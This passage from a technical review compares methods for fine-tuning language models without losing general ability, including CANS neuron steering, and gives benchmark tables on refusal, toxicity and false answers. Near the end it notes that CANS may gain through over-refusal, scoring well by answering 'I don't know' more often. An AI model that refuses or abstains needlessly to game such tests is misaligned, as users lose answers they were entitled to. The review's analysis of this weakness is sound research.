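| WinoGrande | Fixed options | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Fixed options | 47.9 | 39.3 |
| Following detailed instructions | Written | 73.3 | 50.4 |
| Programming | Written | 60.1 | 45.4 |
| Competition mathematics | Written | 72.3 | 52.9 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Written | 21.5 | 10.7 |
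| Refusing harmful requests | Written | 77.2 | 65.2 |

Average scores fell by 2.4 points on the four tests with fixed options, almost entirely because of TruthfulQA, and by 16.0 points on the five that require written answers. At the highest learning rate, across all three tasks and two training methods, scores fell by 3 to 8 points with fixed options and 20 to 49 with written answers.

One reason may be that small errors add up over a long answer. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, and fine-tuning raises this to 0.5%. It would then complete a 200-token solution without such a mistake 37% of the time instead of 82%. On a question that requires a single letter, the same change would lower accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Real models can sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller.

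The scoring method also matters. For MMLU, Joshi and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the available options. A model can do well on such a test even if the answers it would write itself are unusable. Zhang and colleagues had their models write the letter of their answer, which makes their test more sensitive to problems with the form of the answer. This may be why MMLU scores hardly changed in the law run, while full fine-tuning in I-CAN-Debias lowered the general score to about 30%.

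The general score in I-CAN-Debias includes TruthfulQA, and the TruthfulQA score fell in the law run. I-CAN-Tune's general score rose slightly in every model, so forgetting on the scale of the law run seems unlikely, though smaller losses could have gone unnoticed. Small losses could also have gone unnoticed in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues, whose three tests of forgetting all had fixed answer options.

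Joshi and colleagues suggest checking whether a model has lost the underlying knowledge by testing the same ability in two ways: having the model choose an answer and having it write one. A model that can still pick the right solution to a mathematics problem but can no longer write one has probably kept much of the knowledge and lost the ability to use it in an answer.

Measuring every ability takes a lot of resources and may be unnecessary. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, most abilities rose and fell together, and checking only MMLU, competition mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as checking all nine abilities. A study of fairness training could run those three tests and both forms of BBQ before and after training.

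### When a low learning rate is not enough

Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, found that lowering the learning rate did not solve the problem of forgetting. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, using only 16 to 256 examples. With full fine-tuning at rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the model soon lost much of its ability to answer general-knowledge questions. When given instructions for other tasks, it labeled the words in them instead of following them. At 0.0001, it avoided severe forgetting but did not learn the task properly.

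LoRA learned the labels from 64 examples and kept the model's general knowledge, but with 512 or more examples it also caused forgetting. Full fine-tuning changed the weights over ten times as much as LoRA, so LoRA may have done better partly because it changed them less.

These results conflict less with those of Joshi and colleagues than they seem to. The lowest learning rate Bohnet and colleagues tried for full fine-tuning was the highest that Joshi and colleagues tried, and the latter's best-balanced runs used rates of 0.00002 to 0.00005. But it is odd that Gemma failed to learn at 0.0001 when Qwen learned much harder tasks at lower rates. The small number of examples, the number of updates or the optimiser could explain this. Bohnet and colleagues show single runs and note that some setting may teach the task without catastrophic forgetting.

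Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger counterexample in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fully fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal, using ten passes over 40,000 English meal descriptions and a learning rate of only 0.00001. The average error fell from 35.3 to 16.4. But when the prompt contained a request unrelated to food, the models detected this only 22.6% of the time, down from 98.8% before training. When the meal description was in another language, they replied in that language 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%.

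Ten training passes are a lot, and fewer might have done less damage. The training data probably also mattered. Every example described food and had an English answer, so nothing in the data discouraged the models from treating all requests as meals or always answering in English. I-CAN-Tune's matched pairs guard against such habits, whereas freezing weights or lowering the learning rate doesn't change which behaviors the examples reinforce.

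Tang and colleagues also tested 16 mathematics and programming models that other developers had fine-tuned. Across these and the nutrition models, general scores were on average 33.2 points lower than before fine-tuning. Their remedy, SFT-as-context, leaves the weights alone and uses both versions of a model:

1. The fine-tuned model answers the question.
2. The original model receives the question, that answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.
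3. The original model writes the final answer.

This recovered on average 94.2% of the gap in general ability between the two versions and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. In the nutrition task, the error was 18.4, and the combined system recognised 98.0% of the requests that weren't about food. Giving the fine-tuned model its own answer to revise did not help, so the recovery depends on the original model, not just on a second attempt.

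The method requires keeping two models and running both for every question. It also gives the final decision to the original model, which still has its faults. In a fairness task, that model might accept a debiased answer, or it might reject "can't tell" and give a stereotyped answer instead. Tang and colleagues didn't test this. BBQ would be a suitable first test because it would show whether the fairness gain remains and whether the original model corrects needless "can't tell" answers.

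### Attention layers and feed-forward layers

I-CAN-Tune trains only attention neurons, which may protect general ability regardless of which ones it selects. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), researchers at the University of Illinois trained models that accept both images and text on five new tasks in sequence. When they trained only the attention projections, the models learned the tasks well and showed no drop on tests of other abilities.

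Training the feed-forward layers caused more forgetting, which the paper links to a shift in the words a model tends to produce. For example, after training on a counting task, a model became more likely to output numbers, even when the question didn't require them. The more a model's output shifted, the more its scores on other tests fell. Scores that fell after the counting task mostly recovered when the model was then trained on PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, although that task had little in common with the tests.

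The researchers then trained W_gate and W_up but froze W_down, the feed-forward matrix that writes most directly to the output. LLaVA-OneVision learned the new tasks very well this way and forgot only a little more than with attention training. When the researchers trained the whole feed-forward part, penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities also reduced forgetting.

VentureBeat reported that these experiments covered only two models. Both answer questions about images. NeST is a reason for caution because it also trains only W_gate and W_up but lost four to five points on MMLU and ARC. Even so, the attention results offer a simple alternative explanation for I-CAN-Tune's stable general scores.

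### CANS: weighing benefit against damage

*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the curvature formula directly. Its method, capability-preserving neuron steering, multiplies each feed-forward neuron's activation by a separate factor, where a factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. It calculates all the factors at once instead of finding them by repeated training.

It needs two numbers for each neuron. The first is the benefit g, which estimates how much the wanted behaviour would increase if the neuron's factor rose slightly. For refusal, Wu and colleagues collect 256 of the model's own refusals and mark the words that signal them, such as "not ethical". The benefit is the slope of those words' log probability with respect to the factor. A negative g means the neuron should be weaker.

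The second number is the cost F, which measures how sensitive the model's ordinary output is to the neuron. The model continues passages from Wikipedia, and for each continuation Wu and colleagues calculate how steeply its log probability would change with the neuron's factor. They square this slope and average over the continuations. The average is the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence is exactly zero before any change and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and only the curvature term remains:

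damage ≈ ½ Σ F × (factor − 1)²

CANS looks for the factors that give the largest total benefit while keeping this damage within a budget ε. At the best solution, a little more damage must buy the same extra benefit from every neuron. Otherwise, one could improve the result by changing one neuron less and another more. Changing a neuron's factor further adds benefit at the rate g and damage at the rate F × (factor − 1), so the change in each factor has to be proportional to g / F. The full solution is:

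factor = 1 + c × g / (F + λ), where c = √( 2ε / Σ [g² / (F + λ)] )

The constant c makes the changes as large as the budget allows. The small added term λ prevents a neuron with an F near zero from getting a very large factor. In the refusal and toxicity experiments, Wu and colleagues also keep every factor between 0.25 and 1.75.

Suppose neuron A has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 100, neuron B has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.005. Ignoring λ, CANS changes A's factor by 0.002 and B's by 0.098, for a total benefit of 0.102. A method that picked the neuron with the larger benefit would choose A, but could change its factor by only 0.01 before using up the budget, for a total benefit of 0.02.

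Unlike this method, I-CAN-Identify looks only for neurons related to the target behaviour. F may also be a better guide to forgetting than deactivation, because it describes the small changes that careful tuning is supposed to make.

### How well CANS works

Wu and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmful requests, produce toxic text and give false answers. In each pair of figures below, the first is the percentage of unwanted outputs and the second is general ability, measured as the average score on MMLU, a reasoning test and an instruction-following test. "Benefit only" means changing the neurons with the largest benefits, up to 8,000 of them, by the same proportion, without considering the harm to general ability.

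| Behaviour and model | Original | LoRA | SN-Tune | Benefit only | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama-3-8B | 14.0 / 68.9 | 2.8 / 65.1 | 7.3 / 66.8 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
| Harmful answers, Qwen3-4B | 15.5 / 74.5 | 8.0 / 74.1 | 15.8 / 74.1 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
| Toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 17.8 / 34.6 | 33.7 / 36.7 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 4.5 / 73.9 | 20.0 / 74.2 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
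| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 / 73.1 | 12.0 / 71.5 | 19.0 / 73.4 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 28.8 / 73.5 | 29.5 / 74.9 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

CANS rescales all of W_down, which holds over a fifth of a model's weights. It greatly reduced unwanted outputs in five of the six cases, and in four cases general ability stayed within 0.1 points of its original level or rose. Changing a large share of the weights therefore doesn't have to cause much forgetting, at least when the changes avoid the sensitive weights.

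Comparing CANS with the "benefit only" column suggests that the cost estimate helps. In Llama-3-8B, both methods almost eliminated harmful answers, but CANS lost 3.6 points of general ability, while the benefit-only method lost 8.6. The methods also differ in how many neurons they change and by how much, so the cost estimate may not explain the whole gap.

A separate experiment avoids that difficulty. Wu and colleagues grouped neurons by their value of F and doubled the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time. Every group had the same number of neurons and the same size of change, but the groups that disturbed the model's output probabilities more also lowered general ability more. In another check, the formula predicted the disturbance to within 20% in almost every case. The doubling experiment is the clearest evidence here that it matters which neurons change, but it only tested rescaling,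 and ordinary training can change a neuron's weights in many other ways.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. Wu and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 with a single learning rate and did not test full fine-tuning. They also stopped LoRA training once it had either lost more general ability than CANS or reduced the unwanted behaviour further, so the results give little evidence of how LoRA would perform with more training. On harmful requests to Qwen3-4B, LoRA lost less general ability than CANS but also removed fewer harmful answers.

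In Wu and colleagues' tests, SN-Tune cut harmful answers by about half in Llama-3-8B but didn't reduce them in Qwen3-4B. Behrouzi and colleagues had found a similar difference between Llama and Qwen models. Wu and colleagues wrote their own version of SN-Tune because the released code worked poorly in their experiments, so these results don't settle how good the original method is either.

Some of CANS's gains may come from over-refusal. One of the "true answers" it learns to promote is "I don't know", and the test of false answers doesn't measure whether a true answer is informative. A model could therefore score well by giving that answer more often. The test of harmful requests has a similar weakness, because it has no matching set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

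Wu and colleagues did not test CANS on fairness, and they warn that preserving general output doesn't guarantee fairness. BBQ would be difficult because, if the marked words were all versions of "can't tell", CANS would strengthen neurons that promote abstention, and the Wikipedia passages would do little to protect answers to disambiguated questions. The data would have to include both ambiguous and disambiguated questions, with the right person's name marked in the disambiguated ones. Even then, CANS scales each neuron by the same factor for every question, so it is unclear whether rescaling could make a model abstain only when the text leaves the answer open.

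Training can teach that distinction, and the sensitivity estimate F could help choose which neurons to train. One could calculate F for the attention neurons in I-CAN-Debias and select those with a good CAN-Score and a low F. These could then be compared with neurons selected by CAN-Score alone, using equal numbers from each layer and the same choice of learning rates. The comparison would show whether avoiding sensitive neurons preserves more ability.
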